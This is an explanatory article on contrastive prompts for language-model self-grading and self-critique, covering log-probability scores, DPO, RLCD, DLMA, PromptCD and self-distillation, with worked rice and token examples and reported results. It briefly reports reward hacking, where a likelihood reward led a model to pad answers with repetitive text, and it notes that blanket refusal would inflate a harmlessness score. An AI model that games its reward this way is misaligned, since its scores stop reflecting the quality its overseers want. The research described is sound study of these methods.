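# Contrastive prompts for self-critique and self-grading in language models

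## How a language model can be asked to judge its own answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it produces an answer piece by piece, following patterns from the very large body of writing it was trained on. Developers also use these models to assess answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt then contains a question, an answer and an instruction to assess the answer. When a model assesses its own answer, this is called self-grading if the output is a number or a choice, and self-critique if the output is a written explanation of what is wrong.

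A contrastive prompt sets good against bad: it may show the judge a correct and an incorrect solution together, or consist of two nearly identical prompts with opposite instructions.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of models as judges to the limits of older methods. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, often miss coherence and creativity, while human ratings are slow and expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a model nears human level in a field, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further.

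A simple question can illustrate the techniques: if a recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of rice, how much do 6 people need? A good answer is "450 g. The recipe allows 75 g a person (300 ÷ 4), and 6 × 75 = 450." A poor answer is "500 g. Two more people at 100 g each makes 200 g extra, and 300 + 200 = 500." The poor answer is as fluent as the good one and about as long, and its addition is correct, but nothing in the recipe supports 100 g a person.

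### Tokens, probabilities and what a judge can return

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these token probabilities. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*:

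P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Multiplying several hundred numbers below one gives a very small result, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. This sum is the text's log-probability. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability would be 0.09 and its log-probability (with natural logarithms) would be −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

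An answer's log-probability is a weak guide to quality on its own. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long answers tend to score below short ones, and some methods average over the tokens for this reason. A likely answer may also be false. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers. If the shortcut in the 500 g answer is common in the training text, that answer could well have the higher log-probability of the two. Judging an answer therefore requires some kind of comparison. One candidate is the contrastive score, the difference between an answer's log-probabilities under a positive prompt, which asks for a desired quality, and a negative prompt, which asks for its opposite.

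A researcher can read three things out of a judging model, the first of which is the probability of an answer. The model processes an existing answer without writing anything, and the researcher needs access to its token probabilities. A variant reads the probability of a verdict instead. Lambert describes how developers ended a prompt with "The answer is:" and checked whether the token "A" or "B" had the higher probability. He adds that with newer models it is more common to let the judge write out its reasoning and then choose.

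A written score is the most familiar read-out. The prompt sets a scale and the judge writes a number. Lambert gives a five-point scale for rating single answers that runs from "incorrect or unhelpful" at 1 to correct, clear and notably helpful at 5. On such a scale the 450 g answer belongs near the top and the 500 g answer near the bottom. The number is generated text, drawn from the model's token probabilities, so the same prompt may yield different scores on different runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a judge's consistency over repeated trials under fixed conditions as a separate property. According to Lambert, a common remedy is to set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. This makes the score more consistent but not more accurate.

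The last read-out is a critique, a written account of what is wrong with an answer and sometimes how to correct it. Li and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which justifies the verdict, from feedback, which contains advice for improving the answer. For the poor rice answer, an explanation might be "the figure of 100 g per person does not follow from the recipe", and feedback might be "divide 300 by 4 first". Li and colleagues consider feedback harder to produce because it requires a workable correction as well as an assessment.

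### One answer, two answers or several

Pointwise judgement rates one answer alone. Pairwise judgement chooses between two answers to the same question, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Groupwise judgement rates or ranks several answers shown together; Li and colleagues call it listwise, as does *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026).

Pairwise and pointwise judgement suit different jobs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judgement with collecting preferences, and pointwise judgement with absolute grading, such as marking a student's solution against a reference answer. Knowing that another pupil did better doesn't help a teacher decide whether the 500 g answer earns any marks. Li and colleagues consider pairwise judgement especially effective where the differences are subtle and hard to quantify. They describe pointwise judgement as simple to apply but say it may miss relative differences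 between candidates.

Lambert reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. It instructs the judge to disregard the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, and to write a short explanation before giving its verdict as A, B or a tie.

In principle, two pointwise scores imply a pairwise choice, and enough pairwise choices imply a ranking. Li and colleagues warn that these conversions are not always reliable with language models. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet choose the second when it sees them together. It may also rank a first answer above a second and the second above a third, but not the first above the third. *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes a related mismatch, the pairwise–pointwise gap, in which pairwise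 verdicts look decisive although the average pointwise scores barely differ. A technique that works in one form therefore needs to be tested separately in another.

### How judgements become training data

Developers often use a model's judgements in training, usually in the form of preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. If the two answers to the rice question were 500 g and 900 g, the 500 g answer could be the chosen one even if both were wrong.

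The label can come from a person, from a model, or from how the answers were produced, for instance when one reaches a verified result and the other does not. Model labels cost far less than human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. A careless human rater makes scattered mistakes that tend to average out over many pairs, but a judging model with a fixed weakness makes the same mistake every time, and the model trained on its labels learns that mistake.

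A reward model is a model trained to give answers a numerical score that later training tries to raise. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a question and an answer. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

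If two answers have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred to the other is 0.5. If their scores differ by 2, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the recorded preferences. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version.

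Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and show that the language model can stand in for the reward model. For each answer, DPO measures how far training has moved its log-probability away from that in a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

−log σ( β × [shift of the chosen answer − shift of the rejected answer] )

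where β is a constant that governs how closely the trained model stays to the reference copy. Each training step raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. With either method the pairs are the raw material, so the quality of the labels limits what training can achieve.

### Where a contrast can enter

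The baseline in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is a judge given only the instruction and two candidate answers. The paper then lists what researchers add to this baseline, including a reference answer and example judgements. A contrast between good and bad can come from these additions, the instruction itself, or the candidates.

The instruction has two contrasting versions, a positive prompt and a negative prompt. For the rice question, the writer might request a correct and careful answer in one and an incorrect and careless answer in the other, keeping every other word the same. The writer needs to know which quality matters, but not how much rice six people eat. The same pair would work for thousands of questions.

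A reference solution is a worked solution given to the judging model, usually with a verified final answer. Here it would show the division, the multiplication and the result of 450 g. Adding an incorrect solution, such as the one that arrives at 500 g, sharpens the contrast by also giving the judge an example of the error. These solutions give the judge a lot of outside information. A judge that has the verified answer can reject 500 g by comparing two numbers, even if it can't solve the problem. Li and colleagues note that judging against references is limited by the quality and variety of the references.

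Scored examples guide the judge indirectly. The prompt might include a question about mixing paint, with one answer that earned 9 out of 10 and another that earned 2. These do not answer the rice question, but they show what a 9 and a 2 look like. Each scored answer is an anchor, which is an example answer or earlier score that shifts how the judge uses the scale. According to Li and colleagues, the choice of examples can also bias the judgement. If people graded the examples, the prompt contains human labels, even though the model may appear to be grading itself without help.

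A model can generate several answers to the same question and compare them, which provides a contrast without outside information. If one answer is 450 g and another is 500 g, they cannot both be right, and the judge can trace the disagreement to the amount per person, which is 75 g in one and 100 g in the other. A judge that sees only the 500 g answer does not get this hint. However, if every answer contains the same mistake, comparing them will not expose it.

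The word "self" in a method's name doesn't reliably indicate how much the model contributed. Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" for any loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and they explicitly allow outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models. Their definition also allows a verified answer at each step, which makes the judge's task much easier.

### Asking for a grade or measuring a shift

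In *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways to turn a prompt into a source of reward. In *direct prompting*, the model follows a grading instruction, such as to rate a response from 1 to 10, and writes the score. In *contrastive prompting*, the model answers the question once under a positive prompt and once under a negative prompt, and the two answers form a preference pair. The label comes from the prompts, so nobody has to read the answers. One of the prompts may be empty, and Cai and colleagues count an original answer and its revision after feedback as such a pair. *Contrastive scoring* compares the probabilities that the model gives an existing answer under the two prompts. The comparison can cover the whole answer or go token by token. A token-by-token comparison could in principle mark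 the "100" in the poor rice answer as the suspect part.

The scheme classifies methods by how they extract the signal, regardless of what else the grading prompt contains. A judge that writes a score is still using direct prompting even if its prompt includes a reference solution and two graded examples.

Cai and colleagues expect contrastive scoring to give a finer signal than direct or contrastive prompting. Both prompting methods depend on the model understanding the instruction and expressing it in the text it generates, which takes considerable skill in following instructions and writing. The probabilities might change with the prompt even when the generated text does not, and so provide "more subtle and precise signals". Part of the added precision comes from having fewer ties, since two answers can both receive an 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, but their log-probability differences will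 almost never be equal. The measure has a precedent in DPO, whose implicit reward is also a difference of log-probabilities, taken between two versions of a model instead of two prompts.

Still, this argument only supports expecting a finer signal, which can still be wrong. The difference between the two prompts may reflect a confident tone, or words that happen to echo the positive prompt, as much as correctness. If a model cannot tell whether 75 g or 100 g per person is right, its probabilities contain no hidden knowledge of the answer.

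Every technique therefore needs separate tests of whether its judgements track quality and whether acting on them improves the answer. For the rice question, researchers can check the judgement against a verified answer. Questions about tone or tact have no verified answer, so researchers compare the judge with people or with a stronger model. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes correlation with human preference as a frequent measure of pairwise judges. A judgement can be acted on through training, through picking the best of several candidates, or through self-refinement, in which a model revises its answer using its own feedback. Cai and colleagues observe that a reward model's ability to tell good outputs from bad is often hard to translate into better outputs. For example, a model might correctly give the 500 g answer a 2 out of 10, then revise it to 600 g, which is also wrong.

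## Producing and scoring answers with opposed instructions

Opposed instructions can produce preference pairs or score finished answers. Researchers developed both uses in 2023 and 2024 on small models that are now several generations old, so the early figures show only what those models could do.

### When the prompt supplies the label

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a model, often the same one, picks the better. Because both answers come from one prompt, they tend to be about equally good, so the choice between them is mostly noise. In one example, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone and both answers help the user do so, but LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, gave the second answer a 0.577 probability of being better.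 About 60% of the pairs in that data set had probabilities even closer to 0.5.

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) changes how the answers are generated. It turns each question into two prompts by adding a few words in parentheses just before the assistant's answer begins. These words describe the answer as harmless in one prompt and harmful in the other. The model answers both prompts, and RLCD automatically labels the answer to the harmless prompt as the preferred one. The pairs are then used to train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. People supply only the questions and the wording of the prompts.

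The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce answers with the desired quality, but the two should otherwise look as similar as possible, because the preference model learns from every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the positive prompt were long and formal and the negative one short and casual, training might reward formality too. Yang, Klein and colleagues advise spending more effort on matching the wording than on making the prompts more strongly opposed, since training amplified even a mild contrast. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness but only one for helpfulness.

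The method sacrifices hard examples for more accurate labels. A classifier usually learns most from cases near the boundary between good and bad, but only if the labels are right, and a weak judge labels those cases badly. Ranking RLCD's two responses to the insulting claim doesn't require a careful judge, because the positive prompt produced a warning that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while the negative prompt produced cheerful encouragement.

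To test the method, Yang, Klein and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on pairs from LLaMA-7B itself and from the larger LLaMA-30B. Human raters then compared the trained models' answers on 200 examples per task, using an eight-point scale. The table gives the average rating for RLCD first and for RLAIF second. The two ratings add up to 9, so 4.5 each would be a draw.

| Quality rated | Pairs from the 7B model | Pairs from the 30B model |
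|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 – 3.38 | 4.71 – 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness questions | 4.64 – 4.36 | 4.50 – 4.50 |
| Helpfulness on ordinary questions | 5.88 – 3.12 | 4.51 – 4.49 |
| Quality of story outlines | 5.97 – 3.03 | 4.76 – 4.24 |

RLCD clearly leads on three of the four measures with the 7B model, but its lead almost disappears with the 30B model. At 30B, GPT-4, which served as a second judge on 1,000 examples, preferred RLAIF's story outlines in 64.1% of cases.

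In a further experiment, Yang, Klein and colleagues kept the answers that the opposed prompts had produced but replaced the automatic labels with a judging model's verdicts. At 7B this made the results much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the version with automatic labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. At 30B the figure was 54.6%, and the judge's labels did better for story outlines. The small model could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not tell them apart afterwards. Much of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF therefore came from the weakness of the judge it replaced. A model that judges well has less to gain from RLCD, although the researchers did not test anything larger than 30B.

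The negative answers improved helpfulness but made almost no difference to harmlessness. As a control, the researchers trained a model by ordinary imitation on only the answers to the positive prompt. At 7B, human raters scored RLCD 5.73 to 3.27 against this control on helpfulness and 4.51 to 4.49 on harmlessness. RLCD's preference model also matched human labels poorly. On human-labelled pairs, it picked the human choice 52.4% of the time for harmlessness and 64.4% for helpfulness. RLAIF's preference model did worse, with 35.6% and 60.6%.

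### Scoring an answer under both prompts

A label that depends only on the prompt will sometimes be wrong, because text generation is partly random. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked how to make someone cry. The model suggested telling them that you never loved them when given the positive prompt, and cutting onions when given the negative prompt. RLCD would label the cruel answer as better because it came from the positive prompt.

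Their method, DLMA (direct large model alignment), begins like RLCD, with one answer from each prompt. It then adds a check. The model processes each answer again under both prompts, and the researchers record four log-probabilities. With *a*₁ for the answer written under the positive prompt *p*₊, *a*₂ for the one written under the negative prompt *p*₋, and *q* for the question, the score of the pair is

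R = log [ P(a₁ | p₊, q) / P(a₁ | p₋, q) ] − log [ P(a₂ | p₊, q) / P(a₂ | p₋, q) ]

Each logarithm is the contrastive score of one answer, and R is the gap between the two. Suppose the model returns these values:

| | Log-probability under p₊ | Log-probability under p₋ | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −42 | −55 | 13 |
| a₂ | −60 | −52 | −8 |

Then R = 13 − (−8) = 21. The positive prompt made the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and both changes favour *a*₁. For the pair about making someone cry, R was −6.0, which correctly favours the answer about onions.

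The subtraction within each answer removes whatever makes a text likely regardless of the prompt, such as common words and stock phrases. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a reward without this subtraction. The reward was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens given the question. Training raised the average from −1.50 to −0.68, but a rating of answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

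### How the score enters training

DLMA trains the model with a modified version of DPO, which subtracts a margin from the usual comparison of the two answers' shifts:

−log σ( β × [shift of a₁ − shift of a₂] − β₁ × clamp(R) )

The clamp replaces scores above 40 with 40 and scores below −40 with −40, so that one extreme pair cannot dominate. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and β₁ to 0.2, so the margin in the worked example is 0.2 × 21 = 4.2. Training must open a gap of 42 between the shifts of the two answers to bring the expression in the outer brackets up to zero, because 0.1 × 42 = 4.2. In plain DPO, that expression starts at zero. A pair with a high score therefore has a stronger and longer-lasting effect on training than a pair with a low one.

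A negative score weakens the training update but does not reverse the label. With R = −6, the margin is −1.2, and the loss still falls when *a*₁ becomes more likely and *a*₂ less likely. At the start of training, the update has a weight of about 0.23, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO and 0.985 in the example with R = 21. At the lower limit of −40, the weight is close to zero. For the pair about making someone cry, DLMA thus reduces the damage from the wrong label without correcting it.

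### Why the score might measure quality

Liu and colleagues derive a link between R and the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that even an unfinished answer has a quality *r*, which each new token raises or lowers. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that a new token improves the answer as σ(*r* with token − *r* without token).

They then treat the two prompts as competitors for the same token. If the token has probability P₊ under the positive prompt and P₋ under the negative one, the positive prompt wins with probability P₊ / (P₊ + P₋), which equals σ(log P₊ − log P₋).

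The central assumption is that prompts exist for which these two probabilities are equal. If so, the change in quality from each token equals log P₊ − log P₋. Adding up these changes over an answer gives its final quality minus a starting value that depends only on the question. Subtracting one answer's total from the other's cancels the starting value and leaves R.

An example in the paper makes the assumption plausible. A user writes "I hate my teacher", and the answer so far is "That is". The next word might be "good", which endorses the hatred, or "not", which leads away from it. Presumably, "good" is more likely under a prompt that permits any content, and "not" is more likely under one that requires ethical conduct.

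However, the assumption requires this to hold for every token and in exact proportion. A comma or a polite opening can become more likely under the positive prompt without making the answer safer, yet under the derivation each such change would count as a gain in quality. The assumption is also only that suitable prompts exist, and it provides no way to check whether a particular pair qualifies. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may be a little strong". The rest of the derivation follows from the assumption by algebra, so the case for the score depends on experiments.

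### A guess about where the answer came from

Bayes' rule gives a reading of the score that needs no assumption about quality. Imagine that someone flips a fair coin to choose between the two prompts and shows only the answer that the model then writes. The log-odds that the positive prompt was in use are

log [ P(p₊ | a, q) / P(p₋ | a, q) ] = log [ P(a | p₊, q) / P(a | p₋, q) ]

because the equal starting chances cancel. The contrastive score is therefore the model's log-odds about the origin of the answer. In the worked example, a score of 13 means odds of about 440,000 to 1 that *a*₁ came from the positive prompt. A score of −8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1 that *a*₂ came from the negative one.

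The prompt that produced an answer doesn't always indicate the answer's quality. Any trace of the prompt, even a borrowed phrase, raises the odds that the answer came from it. One of the negative prompts in the paper tells the model that it can "generate any kind of content". In a pair that scored 29.9, one answer includes the remark that, as an AI, it is able to generate content that may help. In a pair that scored 50.2, the worse answer begins "By generating content". Both answers are bad, but the repeated wording may account for part of their scores. By contrast, a pair about running a property scam scored only 6.5, although one answer warned about such scams and the other explained how to run one.

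Two papers from 2026 examine related scores, which measure how the probability of an answer changes when the model also sees feedback or a reference solution. One of them, *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows that under a Bayesian reading, the score summed over all tokens equals the pointwise mutual information between answer and feedback, which measures how much more likely each makes the other. Both reasoning about the specific question and habits that would fit any question can raise this sum. The paper's remedy is to lower the score of answers that remain likely when the model sees an unrelated question instead.

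*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, distinguishes how a model's predictions change when its prompt contains more information from how the expected result changes when one token changes. The score measures the change in predictions, although training requires the change in expected result. The 10% of tokens about which the model was most uncertain carried 57–71% of the total training weight, even though the score was least informative about the quality of reasoning at those tokens.

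### The effect of length

R adds up differences over all tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the answers. Suppose every token of a harmless answer has a log-probability 0.1 higher under the positive prompt than under the negative one. An answer of 50 tokens then has a contrastive score of 5 and one of 300 tokens has a score of 30, even if they are equally harmless. Plain log-probability can only fall as an answer gets longer, but the contrastive score can rise or fall, so a long answer that is more likely under the negative prompt scores far below zero.

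This makes sense for guessing an answer's origin, since a longer text contains more clues, but it makes less sense for judging quality, because an answer six times as long is not six times as harmless. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this effect, but then one dangerous sentence in a long and otherwise harmless answer would barely change the average. DLMA keeps the sum, as its derivation requires, and relies on the limits of −40 and 40 to contain extreme scores.

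### How well the score matched other judges

Liu and colleagues tested the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set with human preference labels. They used Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. They scored pairs of answers that the models had written under the opposed prompts, as well as pairs already in the data set. For comparison, they asked the same models directly which answer was better. The table shows how often each method agreed with GPT-4 and with people.

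| Judge | Own answers: GPT-4 | Own answers: people | Existing answers: GPT-4 | Existing answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, asked in words | 55.5% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama2-7B, contrastive score | 77.4% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama2-13B, asked in words | 56.5% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama2-13B, contrastive score | 81.6% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama2-70B, asked in words | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

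The contrastive score did far better than written verdicts on the models' own answers. The 7B model's probabilities agreed with people more often than the written verdicts of a model ten times its size. This supports Cai and colleagues' expectation that probabilities can contain information missing from a model's written output. The score was close to chance on the existing answers, as were the written verdicts of the two smaller models.

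The high figures may partly reflect the judge recognising which prompt produced each answer. In the models' own pairs, one answer always came from the positive prompt, and most scores were above zero. A judge that recognised only the prompt would agree with people in every pair where the prompts had worked as intended. The size of the score was also informative. GPT-4 preferred the positive-prompt answer in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with scores above 30. Liu and colleagues also scored pairs in which both answers came from the same prompt, so the judge could not use origin to pick the better one. GPT-4's preference still rose with the score. This is the best evidence that the score measures more than origin, although they report it as a trend and not as a rate of agreement.

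### What the score added to training

GPT-4 compared answers to PKU-SafeRLHF questions from DLMA-7B, the Llama2-7B model after training, with those from other models. It rated DLMA-7B's answers better than the starting model's in 55% of cases and worse in 8%, with the rest tied. Against RLCD, another method that uses no human labels, it rated DLMA-7B's answers better in 43% of cases and worse in 25%.

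Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time, show which parts mattered:

| DLMA-7B compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version whose answers all came from the same prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| A version trained by reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| A version without the score | 30% | 17% | 53% |

Generating the answers with opposed prompts contributed most. The contrastive score also helped, but GPT-4 rated more than half of the cases as ties whether or not the score was used.

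Liu and colleagues also compared DLMA-7B with models trained on the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. DLMA-7B won 45% of comparisons and lost 34% against a model trained on those labels with DPO. Against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on the labels, it won 40% and lost 38%. That is about 800 wins and 760 losses on the 2,000 test questions, a gap that chance could easily produce, though Liu and colleagues describe DLMA as surpassing RLHF. Matching RLHF without human labels would still be notable for a model of this size.

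Repeating the whole procedure brought smaller gains each time. The second round won 33% of comparisons against the first and lost 23%, and the third won 21% against the second and lost 18%.

### Why the score works only on the model's own text

The near-chance results on existing answers fit the Bayesian reading. The formula gives the odds that one prompt rather than the other produced an answer, but neither prompt produced these answers. Liu and colleagues give a related explanation, that two answers from the same model usually differ only in the quality the prompts address, while answers from elsewhere also differ in style, which shifts the probabilities too. On the existing answers, GPT-4's preferences were about the same at every level of the score.

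*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same first author, found the same limit in a different kind of training. It gave each token its own weight in DPO. One way of setting the weights was to compare the token's probabilities under a prompt for a harmless assistant and a prompt for a harmful one. These weights did not help with Mistral-7B and the existing human-labelled pairs. An automatic safety classifier rated 80.1% of the trained model's answers as safe, against 81.2% after plain DPO. With pairs that Llama2-7B had written itself, the weights raised the share of safe answers from 49.8% to 68.3%.

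The follow-up also casts doubt on the earlier paper's finding that self-generated pairs work better than human-labelled ones. In the follow-up, plain DPO on human-labelled pairs gave Llama2-7B 74.4% safe answers, more than either version trained on self-generated pairs. The two experiments differ in their measures and training details, so neither is conclusive, but the advantage over human labels is clearly not stable.

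The restriction to the model's own text is less of a problem for self-grading than for a general judge, because a self-grading model grades only its own answers. But it means the score can't be used to compare a model's answers with those of a person or another system.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has applied the contrast to newer models, mostly to shape what they write. *RLCSD* (2026) performs the same subtraction with a correct and an incorrect reference solution in place of the instructions. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to opposed instructions. It uses Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and mathematics problems without their solutions.

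The model first attempts a problem and then writes a negative instruction suited to it, for instance to act as a careless reasoner. Two frozen copies of the model process the attempt, one with the negative instruction and one with the problem alone. Each token receives the weight

G = max( 0, P(token | negative instruction) − P(token | problem alone) )

A token with probability 0.30 under the negative instruction and 0.10 without it has a weight of 0.20. A token equally likely in both cases has a weight of zero. Training then makes the weighted tokens less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The method compares a negative condition with a neutral one and uses no positive prompt.

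Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 1.7B model, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model. The 4B model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students, rose from 23.8% to 35.8%. These gains came without verified answers in training, so the contrast can help models newer than Llama 2.

Another finding makes it less certain that the meaning of the negative instruction is responsible for the benefit. Pei and colleagues replaced that instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which are not the opposite of careful reasoning, and report results competitive with the standard method. Much of the benefit may come from steering the model away from the answers it would give when distracted, whatever the cause of the distraction.

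They also compared the weights given to tokens that concern the task and tokens that concern style. Style tokens received on average 3.5 times the weight of task tokens when the negative instructions were written from the problem alone, and 2.6 times with Wikipedia articles. The other methods compared had higher ratios, one of them 5.4. Even so, opposed contexts still change how a model writes more than what it works out, and a score that adds up these changes over an answer would also give more weight to style than to the task.

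### Applying the contrast while the model writes

The contrast can also be applied during generation, without training. Cai and colleagues list several such methods, including ROSE (2024), which contrasts a positive prompt with its reverse to make answers safer. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several qualities and to models that process images.

A positive prompt often moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. In one test, the positive prompt gave Llama 2 a made-up statement that the official language of France is English, and the model had to answer accordingly. The prompt raised "English" from fourth to second among the possible next tokens, but "French" remained slightly more likely, so the model still wrote "French".

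PromptCD runs the model under both prompts at every step and gives each possible next token the score

log P(token | positive prompt) − γ × log P(token | negative prompt)

where γ sets the strength of the contrast and is 0.5 in the main experiments with text. Suppose "French" has probability 0.50 under the positive prompt and 0.80 under the negative one, which tells the model to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose "English" has 0.30 and 0.02. "French" then scores −0.69 + 0.11 = −0.58, and "English" scores −1.20 + 1.96 = 0.75. The order has flipped. PromptCD adds the selected token to both versions of the text, so that the next comparison starts from the same words.

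The formula needs a safeguard because a nonsensical token with probability 0.001 under the positive prompt and 0.0000001 under the negative one would score 1.15, higher than both sensible words. PromptCD therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the positive prompt is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Without this rule, the share of Llama 2's answers that contained either the remembered or the supplied answer fell from 77.8% to 30.7%. This failure is easy to miss when a contrastive score is applied to finished answers, because the model already avoided most nonsense when it wrote them.

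Bi and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured helpfulness as faithfulness to a supplied text. For honesty, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For harmlessness, they measured the share of attacks that failed to produce harmful content. The table shows the unmodified model first and PromptCD second.

| Model | Answers that follow the supplied text | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | Attacks resisted |
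|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43.4% → 76.0% | 33.7% → 42.6% | 40.6% → 96.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 43.9% → 72.7% | 32.0% → 49.2% | 12.2% → 95.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.2% → 86.2% | 48.6% → 50.8% | 9.9% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% → 90.4% | 46.9% → 55.0% | 17.6% → 76.0% |

These gains combine the effect of the contrast with the effect of giving the model a better instruction. For faithfulness, Bi and colleagues also tested ordinary prompts that tell the model to follow the text. The better of two such prompts took Llama2-7B to 74.6%, so the contrast added less than two points. On Llama3-8B, an ordinary prompt reached 74.4% and beat PromptCD. On Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the contrast added about 13 and 8 points. The contrast more consistently reduced answers from memory that contradicted the text. On Llama2-7B, these fell from 15.4% with the better prompt to 6.4% with the contrast.

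The harmlessness test compares PromptCD only with the unmodified model and two methods that alter the model's weights, so it doesn't show how much a safety instruction alone would have achieved. The test also consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do very well.

For models that process images, PromptCD compares the model's visual attention under two prompts. The positive prompt is the question about the image, and the negative prompt is a request for a general description. Dividing one attention pattern by the other highlights the regions that matter for the question, and the method crops the image to them. On V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 38.7% to 66.5%, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.8% to 58.1%.

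The strength of the contrast, γ, has to be moderate. For Llama2-7B, faithfulness averaged 78.9% with γ at 0.5 but only 70.5% with γ at 0.8. Processing two prompts at every step also slows decoding. In text generation, PromptCD took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

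## Grading single steps with correct and incorrect reference solutions

DLMA gives each answer a single contrastive score. A long mathematical solution can fail because of a single wrong step, so training would benefit from a score for each token or step. Several methods from 2026 obtain such scores by using reference solutions, instead of opposed instructions, as the contrast.

### One reward for a whole solution

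Many reasoning models learn from problems whose final answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failed attempt is −0.38.

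GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so in the 500 g answer to the rice question it penalises the correct addition as much as the invented 100 g per person. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

On-policy self-distillation adds a separate value for each token. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has written itself, and "distillation" means that it learns from another model's probabilities, which here come from a copy of the same model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the copy's prompt contains the problem and a worked solution. The copy then processes the finished attempt without writing anything new. In the simplest version, the signal for a token is

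e = log P(token | problem, reference, earlier tokens) − log P(token | problem, earlier tokens)

A positive value means the reference made the token more likely. In the 500 g answer, "100" should become less likely when the prompt contains a solution that uses 75 g per person. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while some later methods use only the token the model wrote.

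### How a reference changes the style

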